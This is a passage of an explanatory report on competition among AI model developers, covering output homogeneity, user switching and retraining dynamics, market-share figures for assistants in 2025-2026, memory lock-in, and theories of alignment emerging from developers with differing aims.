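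The models had difficulty diverging even though they could produce other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had each model list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, copies of the same model agreed 12% of the time. Different models agreed 4% of the time, about as often as people who were trying to differ. Other changes helped less. Raising the temperature had no statistically significant effect, and models answering as personas based on the human participants still diverged less than people did.

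These results probably overstate how much models would diverge in everyday use, because the models were told that a different answer would earn a reward. Someone who asks for a company name doesn't usually mention that many other founders are asking too, so the 37% agreement between different models is the more relevant figure, though naming a colour is a much narrower task than naming a company.

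A market can sometimes give models information that leads them to spread out their choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulated a freight market in which 50 AI agents chose among 20 carriers every day for a month. On the first day, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same carrier, which received up to 76% of requests. That carrier ran out of capacity and its price rose, so the agents began to use others, including new ones with no customer ratings. Showing the agents how much capacity each carrier had left reduced concentration by a third. Splitting the agents among the three companies' models had no clear effect on concentration.

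Choosing a carrier by price and reliability differs from writing a story because some carriers are better than others, so sensible models should often agree. Still, in the simulation, a visible penalty for crowding spread choices more than a mix of models did.

### What demand has to look like

Competition pushes models apart only if people are worse off when others get the same output. Raghavan gives the example of teachers who use AI to write homework problems. It doesn't matter if other teachers set similar problems until some of them publish the solutions and students find them. For many requests, duplication is harmless. Someone who asks how to treat a burn loses nothing when a million other people get the same advice, so developers gain by giving the best answer rather than an unusual one. Sometimes people benefit from sameness, as with file formats or coding conventions. Raghavan's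 analysis leaves out such markets, where competition would probably push models together.

Unusual tastes must also be worth serving. In Wei and colleagues' model, a platform gains by leaving a uniform market only if

(share of users it wins) × (their score with the new model) > T / N

where *T* is the average score of the model everyone else runs. If the scores are similar, a group with 10% of users needs more than ten platforms before one of them gains by specialising in it, and a group with 1% needs more than a hundred. This is the same 1/*n* rule as in Raghavan's example. A small group could get round it by paying more per person, which helps specialist professions more than speakers of a minority language in a poor country. Neither theory includes the cost of building and running a separate model, which would make small groups even harder to serve.

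Users also have to notice when another model suits them better and switch to it. Both theories assume this, and they leave out what developers might learn from the users who leave. Competition for leaderboard rank can reduce diversity if every developer aims for the answers that most raters prefer.

Even where demand rewards difference, the market may supply too little of it. Raghavan points out that some of the value of varied work goes to people who never pay for it. For example, AI developers benefit from variety in the public text they use to train models, but the writers receive nothing for adding to that variety, so they have no reason to consider that benefit when deciding what to write.

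## What happens when users can leave a model that serves them badly?

Developers learn from the people who use their products, so when people move from one AI service to another, both services can change. Wei and colleagues study platforms that choose from a fixed pool of models, and leave the effects of repeated retraining to future work. Other researchers have studied markets in which services keep retraining on data from their current users.

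In these markets, each group of users shifts towards the service that makes smaller errors for it. Each service then retrains on its current users, which makes it better for them and often worse for everyone else. That changes which service suits each group, so the cycle repeats.

### A group that leaves

Suppose that 80% of people, group A, want the answer 0 to some question, and the other 20%, group B, want the answer 1. The numbers could stand for two styles of writing, with mixtures of the two in between. A user's loss is the squared distance between the answer they get and the answer they want. If a service can't tell the groups apart and everyone uses it, its average loss for an answer *x* is

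average loss = 0.8x² + 0.2(1 − x)²

This is lowest at *x* = 0.2, where A's loss is 0.04 and B's is 0.64. Now a rival appears that answers 0.3, perhaps because its developer trained it on a small sample in which B happened to make up 30%. A stays, since its loss would rise to 0.09 with the rival. B would reduce its loss by 0.15, to 0.49, by moving.

If the burden of switching is greater than 0.15 for B, in the same units, B stays and the rival gets no users. If it is smaller, B moves. The original service then has only A's data and drifts to 0, and the rival has only B's data and drifts to 1.

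| | A's answer | A's loss | B's answer | B's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses one service | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.64 |
| B has just moved | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.49 |
| Both services have retrained | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Whether the second model matters here depends on how easily users can switch. The more similar the rival is, the easier switching must be for B to move. If the rival answered 0.21, B would gain only 0.016 by moving, and a tiny obstacle to switching would keep it in place. Leading models often give similar answers to creative requests, so even small obstacles to switching matter.

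The threshold of 0.15 assumes that all B users switch or stay together. If a few of them find switching easy, they may go first. The rival then retrains on them and moves towards 1, so the rest of B's gain from switching rises towards 0.64. A switching cost of 0.4 would therefore keep B from switching only if nobody went first. The rival's developer could also find out what B wants and offer 1 from the start.

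### Why groups end up on separate services

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, prove a general version of this result. They add up everyone's losses:

total loss = Σᵢ Σⱼ βᵢ αᵢⱼ Rᵢ(θⱼ)

Here βᵢ is group *i*'s share of the population, αᵢⱼ is the share of the group's use that goes to service *j*, and Rᵢ(θⱼ) is the group's average loss with that service's model. The total falls when users shift to services that suit them better and when services retrain on their current users, so it never rises, although one group's loss can rise for a while. If both sides keep improving whenever they can, the only stable resting points are local minima, where no small change would lower the total.

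Dean and colleagues show that stable outcomes are segmented, meaning each group uses only one service. To see why, suppose half of A and half of B use each of two services, and both services answer 0.2. Nobody has a reason to switch. But if one service drifts to 0.21, B starts to prefer it and A the other, and retraining then widens the gap. The only exception is when a group splits its use between services that serve it equally well and no other model could serve it better. Dean and colleagues call such an outcome balanced and show that arbitrarily small changes in people's losses can upset it.

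Even after the market segments, several groups may have to share a service, because the theorem covers markets with no more services than groups. Dean and colleagues compare the process to k-means, a method for sorting data points into clusters. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats. Here the groups are the points and the services are the centres, and the market, like k-means, can settle on a poor grouping.

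For example, suppose that three groups want the answers 0, 1 and 3, and make up 40%, 45% and 15% of users. If the two large groups share one of two services, it settles at about 0.53, and the small group gets what it wants from the other. The average loss is 0.21. But if the group that wants 0 has a service to itself, the other two groups share one that answers 1.5. The small group's loss is then 2.25, and the average loss is 0.45. Switching is free, but no group gains by it. The small group's only alternative answers 0, which is even further from what it wants. Dean and colleagues show that the gap between a stable outcome and the best one can be arbitrarily large.

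A third service would solve this group's problem. In a simulation with 50 groups, Dean and colleagues started with two services, repeatedly split one in two, and let the market settle after each split. Total loss fell as the number of services grew, but some groups ended up worse off than before.

### What the result assumes

The proof requires each group's loss to be a convex function of the model's parameters, so that improving a model step by step can't get stuck before reaching the best one. This holds for some simple statistical models but not for the neural networks behind chatbots. Dean and colleagues also assume that what each group wants stays fixed, and that services respond to their current users without planning ahead.

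The theorem requires each group of users to keep shifting until it has left every service that is worse for it. Dean and colleagues describe a group that always leaves 20% of its use with one service, whatever the quality. The theorem does not cover such a group, or one that stays put because switching is expensive or difficult.

The theory also ignores the problem of learning from small amounts of data, which matters in the simulations in *Competing AI* (Ginart, Zhang and Kwon, 2020). Competing services started with the same learning algorithm and small random samples. Users then picked services with some ability to tell which one would be right for them, and only the chosen service got their data. When this ability was high, each of four neural networks that had to recognise five hand postures specialised in one or two of them and did badly on the rest. This specialisation grew out of chance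 differences in the starting samples.

But the number of users was fixed, so each additional service left less data for the others. In one experiment with hand postures, users got the most accurate predictions with 16 services, and less accurate ones with either fewer or more. Adding services therefore helps only while each still has enough users to learn from, and that requirement could be a serious obstacle for a service aimed at a small group.

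Dean and colleagues point to real markets that look segmented. For example, most people who stream music in China use Tencent's services, while most in the Middle East and North Africa use Anghami. They don't claim that retraining is the main cause of this segmentation, and these patterns alone can't show that it is.

### Services that lose competence

A service that specialises in some users may become bad at helping everyone else. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) calls this the overspecialisation trap. The service can't learn to help people who never use it, and those people stay away because it would serve them badly.

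In their model, a user goes to a habitual favourite with probability τ and otherwise picks the service with the lowest loss. They prove that when τ is at least one half, there are markets where some service ends up with an arbitrarily high average loss across the whole population, even though a single model could serve everyone well.

This also shows that models can differ even when users can't switch between them. If A always uses one service out of habit and B always uses another, the services will settle at 0 and 1. Being able to switch matters when the groups start out on the same service, as they did in the first example.

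Narang and colleagues propose that services escape the trap by probing their rivals. A service collects questions typical of the whole population, asks other services for their answers, and trains on those answers alongside its own users' data. If it asks several rivals the same question, it uses the median answer. This works if most of the rivals it asks are good, or if it knows which one is the market leader. It can also work when every rival is overspecialised, if the service knows which rival each kind of user prefers and asks that one.

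Narang and colleagues tested this last method on census data from Alabama, with five services predicting whether people had jobs. Probing raised one service's accuracy across the population from about 60% to about 78%, within about one percentage point of a model trained on everybody. In a further test, 50 probing questions were enough to reach a similar level. However, the researchers invented the users' habits by sorting people into clusters, and their proofs cover only simple models. They also collected rivals' answers only once, at the start, so we don't know what happens when services keep probing each other as they change.

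Language models are probably less prone to the trap than these services. Developers train them on large amounts of public text, so a model can help novelists even if no novelist has used it. The trap is more likely to affect what developers learn from user feedback. Developers also have reasons to work on their models' weaknesses, and *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* found that developers improve their models more in the categories where those models lag.

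### Probing can make services alike

With enough probing questions, Narang and colleagues' guarantee for squared loss takes this form:

loss across the population ≤ constant × [ε(p + 1)/p + B]

Here ε is the lowest average loss that any single model could achieve, *p* is the weight on the rivals' answers, and *B* is the error in those answers. Probing works best when ε is small, meaning one model could serve everyone. In the example with A and B, ε is 0.16 because the groups want different answers to the same question. Suppose the two services have settled at 0 and 1, and each then gives half the weight to its own users and half to the answers that a representative sample of users gets from both services. They would move to 0.1 and 0.6. Each would suit the other's users better, but the gap between them would halve, and both groups would get a worse answer than before.

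Kwon, Ginart and Zou (2022), in *Competition over data*, found a similar effect when services bought data from people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. They simulated 18 services that could offer discounts to users whose data they wanted. In an income-prediction task, a measure of how much the services' predictions differed fell from 0.371 without purchases to 0.187 when each service could buy data from 400 users.

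The data purchases made the average service more accurate, but they often made the services that users chose less accurate. On an insurance task, the accuracy of the chosen services fell from 87.5% to 81.4%. This can happen because users benefit when services make different mistakes. Suppose that half the services are right for each user, and that users can nearly always tell which half. The average service is right 50% of the time, but users choose one that is right nearly 100% of the time. If the services all become identical and are right for 60% of users, the average rises to 60%, but the other 40% of users have no good option. So services that look for data beyond their own users may fix their weaknesses but lose the differences that made switching worthwhile.

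### When users stay with a worse service

Even if users can switch freely, they may stay with a worse service because it has more data. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that repeatedly recommend options of unknown quality and learn from the results. Each platform commits to a learning algorithm, and each user then picks one platform for the whole period.

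If the platforms keep their data separate, users tend to gather on one of them, because more users mean more data and better recommendations. Let R₁(n) and R₂(n) be the benefit to each user when *n* users share platform 1 or platform 2. If all *N* users are on platform 1, nobody gains by leaving alone as long as

R₁(N) ≥ R₂(1)

Suppose everyone uses platform 1 and gets a benefit of 70 each. Platform 2 has a better algorithm that would give each user 90 with everyone's data, but only 60 with one person's. Everyone would be better off if they all moved together, but anyone who moved alone would lose. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that users' benefit in equilibrium can fall anywhere between the best a platform could offer with one user's data and the best it could offer with everyone's. A platform that gets all the users first can keep them even if it provides only the lower of these two benefits.

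Sharing the data removes this advantage but creates another problem. Someone has to try unfamiliar options to learn whether they are good, and whoever tries a bad one is worse off. When platforms share data, each user would rather get safe recommendations and learn from other people's experiments. A platform that experimented as much as would be best for everyone would lose its users to a more cautious rival. Jagadeesan and colleagues find that, in the cases they analyse, users therefore get less than the best possible outcome when both platforms use the same algorithm. They also prove that, in one of these cases, the result is still better than the worst outcome with separate data, so whether sharing helps depends on how badly users would have fared without it.

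All users in this model want the same thing, so it can't show what happens to minorities. But its logic applies to B's decision to leave, because a small service that suits B may still serve B worse than a large one with much more data. Free-riding may also matter for epistemic diversity, because fewer methods and explanations stay in use when people avoid unfamiliar options.

### Does segmentation preserve diversity?

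When A and B shared a service, everyone got 0.2, an answer that nobody wanted. Once they separate, both groups' answers are in use. With shares of 80% and 20%, the effective number of answers rises from 1 to about 1.65, so segmentation preserves diversity across the population. Each person still sees only one answer, though. Fisher and colleagues hope that people will compare biased systems, but people who have already found a system that suits them have little reason to try another.

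How much this matters depends on what 0 and 1 represent. If they are styles of poetry, B now has a service that supports its style, and A loses little by not using it. If they are answers to a factual question, at least one group may be wrong. The loss in these models measures how well a service suits its users, so if people prefer to hear what they already believe, B may leave an accurate service for one that repeats B's mistake. Narang and colleagues think overspecialisation contributes to echo chambers for this reason, although they didn't test whether it changes what people believe.

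Separation can also distort how a service represents people who don't use it. Dean and colleagues imagine that many Western Spotify users make playlists that mix Arabic and Indian music. Spotify might then learn to associate the two in a way that listeners from those cultures find wrong or even offensive. If those listeners use other services, Spotify gets little data that would correct the mistake.

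The number of services also limits how much variety segmentation can preserve. If each service gives one answer, there can't be more answers than services, however many groups there are. With two services and 50 groups, most groups get a compromise between their own preferences and those of the other groups on their service. Differences between the two services' groups survive, but groups that share a service may become more alike.

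### People who belong to several groups

Most people don't belong to just one group. A programmer who writes novels may want one model for code and another for fiction. Dean and colleagues account for this by letting a "subpopulation" be a type of task and letting people divide their time between services. Each type of task then settles on one service, so the programmer uses both. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a survey of people who use AI chat assistants, reports that they use several tools and that different assistants do well for different uses. This suggests that people do divide their time between services, at least among those surveyed.

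Dividing tasks between services doesn't help when one request involves several groups at once. A Welsh-speaking nurse who wants to explain a treatment to a patient in Welsh might find that one service is better at Welsh and another at medicine. She could combine their answers herself, but neither service would see many requests like hers.

People with mixed preferences can even end up worse off when the groups around them separate. Suppose a few people in the example with A and B want 0.5. When everyone shared a service that answered 0.2, their loss was 0.09. Once the services have moved to 0 and 1, their loss is 0.25 whichever they choose. Being free to switch doesn't help them, because neither service is now near what they want and they are too few to shift either one back to the middle.

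## How easily can people switch between AI systems today?

Trying a second AI assistant is easy because the main ones have free versions that run in a web browser. Far fewer people use a second assistant regularly than try one, and even fewer stop using their first.

### How many people use more than one?

Estimates of the share of users who use more than one AI assistant range from 14% to 82%, largely because researchers define use differently. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey from late 2025, found that 82.4% of respondents had used at least two assistants in the past six months, but most respondents came from online technology forums. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) surveyed 1,999 American users in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, but only about 43% relied on different assistants for different kinds of task. Apptopia,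 a firm that tracks phone apps, reports the lowest figure in its monthly series *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). It counted an app only if someone opened it at least five times in a month, and by that standard 86% of American users had one chatbot app, 11% had two and 3% had more.

Apptopia's figure is probably too low, because someone who uses ChatGPT on a phone and Claude in a browser at work counts as using one app. Zou's figure may be too high, because she recruited people from an online panel, which may contain unusually keen users. In her sample, 25% of the ChatGPT users paid for it themselves. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) reports estimates from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that nearly half of US consumers use AI but only 4.5% of consumers pay for a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, which is about one AI user in ten.

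People who try a new assistant mostly keep using their old one too. For four pairs of apps, Apptopia compared the time people spent in their old app in the month before and the month after they downloaded a rival. In three pairs, people kept using the new app but spent more time in the old one than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

### How concentrated is use?

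ChatGPT is the most popular assistant on every measure, but its share depends on what is counted. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) covers website visits, and Big Technology's *The Key Anthropic Numbers You Need To Know Ahead Of Its IPO* covers phone apps, using Apptopia's figures. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) combines the two.

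| Measure (2026) | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main assistant of US users, June | 58% | 25% | 7% | Zou |
| Website visits worldwide, September | 56% | 25% | 10% | Infobae |
| Daily phone-app users in the US, September | 31% | – | 15% | Big Technology |
| Web and app sessions on six chatbots, September | over 81% | – | – | EconoTimes |

Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts as one daily user but can add ten sessions, which may explain part of the gap between the last two rows. The website figures leave out phone apps and programming tools, so they probably understate use of Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

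Visits to AI assistants' websites have become less concentrated. ChatGPT's share has fallen from 71.8% in October 2025. Its visits increased during 2026, but its rivals' visits grew faster. The Hill–Shannon number for the seven largest assistants, a diversity measure that ignores how similar they are, rose from at most 2.7 to about 3.3.

### The Pentagon contract

In early 2026, many people switched AI assistants within a few days. On 27 February, Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own contract. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), the Pentagon had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's, but many users were angry anyway.

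The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often as the day before, according to Sensor Tower's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal with US Department of War* (2026). Over four days, uninstalls averaged three times the previous month's level. Neither figure measures how many people left. Clark's *The End of LLM Loyalty* says that 1.5 million users switched to Claude, but gives no source.

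Apptopia found that Claude's share of daily app users in the US rose from about 4% in February to 10% in March and roughly 17% in May. The contract can't explain all of this, because Claude's share had already more than doubled between January and February, when Anthropic advertised during the Super Bowl. ChatGPT's US share had been falling for longer, from 57% in August 2025 to 42% in February 2026, mainly to Gemini's benefit.

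The change lasted for at least seven months, although the surge did not. Claude's daily users peaked in June and had fallen 12.4% below that peak by August. In September, Claude still had 14.9% of daily app users, compared with 1.4% at the start of the year. (That figure isn't directly comparable with the 17% in May, because Apptopia has since added Meta AI to its count, which makes every other app's share smaller.)

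These figures don't show that the people who came in March stayed, because the share could stay stable while some people left and others joined. NDTV Profit reports that more of Claude's subscribers were cancelling in July and August. Most of Claude's users still used ChatGPT too, and the share who did rose from 58.3% in January to 65.8% in May, according to Apptopia.

Many people can therefore start using another assistant quickly if they have a reason to. Here the reason was a public dispute over how the military could use AI, and people could take a side without knowing whether the two assistants would answer their questions differently.

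### Stored memory

An assistant can store facts about its users, their past conversations and their files, and use them in later answers. People who switch to another assistant lose this stored information unless they can transfer it. In *One Is Not Enough* (2026), an interview study of people who use several models, one participant kept using Gemini for his hobbies because it "knows I'm crazy about birds". He thought he could teach Claude the same things in a day, but found the idea "just too annoying".

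Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this kind of dependence grows over time because the company keeps a detailed record of the relationship, while the user forgets most of it and can't reconstruct it without the company. They expect the effect to be strongest in long relationships that involve health, money or other important matters, and weaker where users can see and delete what the system has stored. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't measure whether the system's memory stops people from leaving.

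*Beyond Benchmarks* calls switching costs negligible because so many of its respondents used several assistants. But people can use several assistants without moving their history between them. In the same survey, people who started with ChatGPT rated it 1.34 points higher on a five-point scale than those who came to it from a competitor. This could be due to habit, or people who have already left one assistant may be harder to please.

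Users can move some of their history themselves by asking the old assistant to write down what it remembers about them and pasting the result into the new one, which is roughly how Anthropic's memory-import tool works. This transfers a summary, and the user has to trust the old assistant to make it complete. ChatGPT also lets people download their conversations, but a file with years of chats is little use unless the new service can read it and pick out what matters.

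Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people obtain, in a machine-readable format, the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. In their guidelines, the EU's data-protection authorities interpret this data to include records of what a person did on the service, but not the conclusions the company drew from those records. A user could therefore obtain the messages in which they mentioned birds, but perhaps not a profile the company inferred from them. Article 20 doesn't require the new company to use the data.

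Article 6(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, requiring the largest platforms to provide free, continuous, real-time access to data that users supply or generate. But it applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, so a popular assistant isn't automatically covered.

### Defaults, employers and price

Many people use whichever assistant their phone offers first. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* reports that, among people who used a built-in assistant for at least one task, 40% used ChatGPT, 40% used Gemini and 37% used the older Google Assistant. PYMNTS attributes the small gaps to the way phones present these products rather than to equal preference. In September 2025, the judge in the US government's case against Google's search monopoly barred Google from signing exclusive distribution contracts for the Gemini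 app, but still allowed it to pay phone makers to preinstall the app or display it prominently.

Microsoft's size hasn't kept people using its consumer Copilot app, which lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026. Microsoft has more influence at work, through the Copilot built into Windows and Office. In Zou's survey, an employer or school provided 72% of paid Copilot plans, compared with 21% of paid ChatGPT plans. People whose employers provide Copilot may be free to choose another assistant at home but not at work.

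Price is less of a barrier to trying an assistant than to using its best version. Few people pay for even one subscription, so most compare free versions, which may be less capable. a16z's *State of Consumer AI 2025* (2025) put the share who pay for more than one at 9%, presumably among people who already pay for at least one.

Most of these figures describe the United States, where every major assistant is available and works well in the main language. Elsewhere, governments and companies limit which assistants people can use. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their assistants in mainland China, and Italy's data-protection authority blocked DeepSeek's assistant in January 2025. Language can also limit choice when nothing is blocked. A Welsh speaker can open the same websites as an English speaker, but has fewer usable assistants to choose from if some of them write poor Welsh.

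### When an intermediary loses a model

Firms can often switch more easily than individuals. Many connect their software to a model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. Clark points out that switching models may only require changing the settings, and that some tools automatically send each request to whichever model is cheapest or best suited to it. He also warns that switching becomes harder once a firm has built its data, customer support and compliance checks around one provider.

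People who use AI models through another company's product depend on that company's relations with the developers. Cursor, a programming tool, lets users choose between models from several companies. SpaceX, which owns OpenAI's rival xAI, bought Cursor, and in August 2026 OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* gives 12 November as the proposed cutoff date.

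Under that plan, programmers could still use OpenAI's models elsewhere, so the number of models on the market would stay the same. But anyone who wanted both Cursor and an OpenAI model would have to give up one. So a tool that makes it easy to switch between models can also create a new obstacle to switching, because its users get used to the tool.

### Will switching become harder or easier?

One forecast is that AI assistants' memory of their users will lock people in. If an assistant has stored years of someone's medical questions, work and family plans, a rival that gives slightly better answers but lacks this history may be worse for that person overall. Dorri and Zwick argue that the problem gets worse as people use one assistant in more areas of life.

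The opposite forecast is that AI agents will make switching almost effortless. An agent could download a user's history, convert it for the new service, test both services on the user's usual requests and cancel the old subscription. The tools Clark describes already do part of this for firms by choosing a model for each request.

Both forecasts could come true for different people. Firms that keep their own data and use models through an API should find switching easier, while individuals who leave their history with one assistant may find it harder. An agent can move only the data that the old service lets it copy. And if people let an agent choose the model, the agent's developer gains much of the power that phone makers have now, and might favour its own models. If most agents ranked models the same way, easy switching could lead most people to the same model.

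### Knowing what the alternatives are

People who are free to switch AI systems still need to know how the alternatives differ to make an informed choice, and often they don't. In Zou's survey, more than 80% of users said they were concerned about how companies use their conversations, but about 60% didn't know whether their own assistant's developer trained models on those conversations. Among people with the same level of concern, those who did know had adopted more privacy protections, such as using temporary chats or deleting their history.

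A training policy is written down somewhere, but users see only the answers they get. This makes it much harder to find out that a model leaves out one side of a historical dispute or always suggests the same few books. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, respondents rated their satisfaction with Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek about equally. The three may be equally good, but people could also be equally satisfied with assistants that differ in ways they never notice.

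Users and non-users also differ in their opinions of an assistant. Zou asked people to rank the assistants by how much they trusted them. Claude was in the top three for 76% of its users, but for only 41% of people who had heard of it without using it. Using Claude may have increased people's trust in it, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to try it.

ChatGPT's lead is much smaller among people who use AI for coding. In Zou's survey, Claude was the main assistant for 7% of all respondents but 33% of those who used AI for coding, close to ChatGPT's 39%. Programmers may be more willing to try new tools. But they can also run the code to see whether it works, whereas someone who asks for an overview of a civil war can't easily tell what the answer left out.

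## Must the models be optimised for different targets?

A choice of AI models helps people only if the models differ in ways those people care about. Models might differ because their developers have different aims. A developer might build a model to please raters, to sell a sponsor's products or to promote a political view, and none of these aims quite matches what a user wants. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel et al., 2025) proves that a user can still do about as well as she would with a model built purely to serve her, as long as the developers' aims differ in the right way.

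### An example with two features

Suppose a reader wants an accurate and enjoyable history book, and cares equally about both qualities. We can write her values as (1, 1), where the first number is the weight she puts on accuracy and the second is the weight on enjoyment. Only three of the thousands of available books would be useful to her, so she asks an AI model what to read.

| Book | Accuracy | Enjoyment | Value to the reader |
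|---|---|---|---|
| Scholarly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entertaining | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Balanced | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

One developer cares only that people read accurate books (1, 0), and another cares only that they enjoy what they read (0, 1). At first, each model recommends its developer's favourite. The reader uses the first model and gets the scholarly book, which is worth nothing to the second developer. If the second developer changes its model to recommend the balanced book, the reader switches and the second developer gets 0.8. The first developer would prefer that she read the scholarly book, but she has no reason to return to a model that recommends it. She ends up with the book that is best for her, although it is neither developer's favourite.

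Now suppose that a hundred developers all care only about accuracy. Every model recommends the scholarly book, and every developer gets 1, the maximum. None of them gains by recommending the balanced book, so the reader never hears of it. Adding more developers with the same aim wouldn't help her, but adding one that cared about enjoyment would.

This works because a book with a higher total for accuracy and enjoyment must be better on at least one of them. So whenever the reader could get a better book, at least one of the two developers would also gain from recommending it. In general, Collina and colleagues require that

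user's utility ≈ w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c, where no wᵢ is negative

Utility is a number that measures how good an outcome is for someone, and Uᵢ is the utility of developer *i*. The constant *c* is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect what anyone prefers. In the example, both weights are 1, because (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). No combination of a hundred (1, 0)s can equal (1, 1), because its second number is always 0. Collina and colleagues call the requirement the convex hull condition. A convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of some points. The weights in an average sum to 1, but the main results also hold for other sums, such as the 2 in the example.

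The weights can't be negative, because developers don't act to make themselves worse off. The two developers therefore don't cover a reader with aims (1, −1), who values accuracy but dislikes entertaining books. Developers with similar aims cover few people. If their aims are (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.4), they cover only readers who value enjoyment 0.2 to 0.4 times as much as accuracy.

The number of developers with each aim doesn't affect which readers are covered. Ninety-nine developers aiming for accuracy and one aiming for enjoyment cover the same readers as fifty of each, although the Hill–Shannon number for their aims is about 1.06 in the first case and 2 in the second. It is also not enough for developers to use different proxies. Two developers could collect separate preference scores that both reward a confident tone, and a user who wants to hear about doubts would not benefit from the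 difference.

### Who commits to what

In Collina and colleagues' game, each developer first decides how its model will respond to anything a user might say, which corresponds to training and releasing a model. The user then learns how all the models behave, and chooses how to question them and what to do with their answers. A particular case comes up only after that. The models know some relevant facts about it, and the user may know others.

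Everyone's utility depends on the facts and on what the user does. A developer gains nothing merely from having its model used, unlike the platforms in Wei and colleagues' market, which choose among existing models to attract users.

The proof is short when the user tries all the models and then picks one. Suppose the developers are in equilibrium, so none can gain by changing only its own model, but the user does worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model.

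1. Any developer could release the perfectly aligned model, and the user would switch to it. The outcome would be the same whichever developer did this.
2. Since no developer gains by doing so, the aligned outcome is no better for any of them than the current one.
3. It is therefore no better on any sum of their utilities with non-negative weights.
4. But one of these sums is the user's own utility, so the aligned outcome is no better for her either, which contradicts the starting assumption.

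If the sum matches the reader's utility only to within ε, she can lose up to 2ε, because the match could be off by ε in each of the two outcomes. With a hundred accuracy developers and her utility rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the best match is off by 0.25. The guarantee therefore limits her loss to 0.5, and in the example she loses 0.3.

When the user consults several models at once, the first step needs a further assumption, because her action could depend on what the other models told her. Collina and colleagues show that the step still holds if a perfectly aligned model could tell her which action is best.

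### Advice from both sides

The developers also have to respond to each other. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's utility is 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. It equals the sum of the two lawyers' utilities, so the condition holds.

Suppose each lawyer ignores the other. The judge would convict everyone if she knew nothing more, so the prosecutor tells her nothing useful. The defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant innocent, and half of the guilty ones too. When the judge hears "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and she acquits. Always being right would get her 2. She gets 5/3 on average, the same as she would get by convicting everyone, so hearing from both lawyers gains her nothing.

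If the prosecutor takes the defence lawyer's strategy into account, he can double his payoff by revealing who is guilty, and the judge then gets every verdict right. Similarly, a user who compares two models with opposite slants may learn little unless each developer has a reason to supply what the other leaves out.

### Do the developers need to want different things?

In one of Collina and colleagues' examples, doctors use AI models sponsored by drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its sponsor's drug. Because each drug has one manufacturer, the average model gives every drug the same bonus, which is absorbed by the constant *c*, and the average is then exactly what the doctor wants. This requires all the manufacturers to be in the market, so the biases don't quite cancel if a cheap generic drug has no sponsor.

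Developers might also all aim for what the user wants and miss in different ways. If their errors are independent and cancel on average, the average of their utilities gets closer to hers as more developers join. Collina and colleagues show that the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of developers satisfies

k > [ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] / (2ε²)

Here "actions" is the number of things the user could do, and "states" is the number of ways the world could be. With 10 of each, 415 developers are enough for a 95% chance of matching the user's utility to within 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Fewer may be enough in practice, but only a handful of companies build leading models. If all the developers make the same error, such as rewarding flattery, averaging over more of them doesn't remove it.

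The condition doesn't require different targets. Developers with the same target can meet it if their errors differ, and a single developer can meet it by wanting exactly what the user wants. Different targets matter when no developer's aims match the user's and the developers all err in the same direction.

### Many users with different values

The first paper considers only one kind of user, but people who use the same models want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the game to many kinds of user. It compares personalised models, which can treat each user differently, with anonymous models, which follow the same rule for everyone. An assistant that remembers its users is personalised, and a model that anyone can download is anonymous.

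Their first condition, weak market alignment, has two parts:

developer j's utility ≈ Σᵢ λⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + cⱼ

user i's utility ≈ Σⱼ wⱼᵢFⱼᵢ + cᵢ

Fⱼᵢ measures how well user *i*'s choice suits developer *j*, and λⱼᵢ measures how much the developer cares about that choice. None of the weights is negative. In the first line, a developer's interests split into a separate part for each user. In the second, the parts that concern a given user add up to what she wants.

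If some developers meet this condition and models are personalised, every user does nearly as well in equilibrium as she would with a model built for her. The earlier argument applies to each user separately, because a developer can offer one user something better without changing what it tells anyone else.

However, the guarantee compares each user's outcome with what they would get from an aligned model that has only the information these developers share. Different aims help in this theory, but it doesn't ensure that anyone hears about something only one model knows, such as details of medical care in rural Wales.

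### When everyone gets the same model

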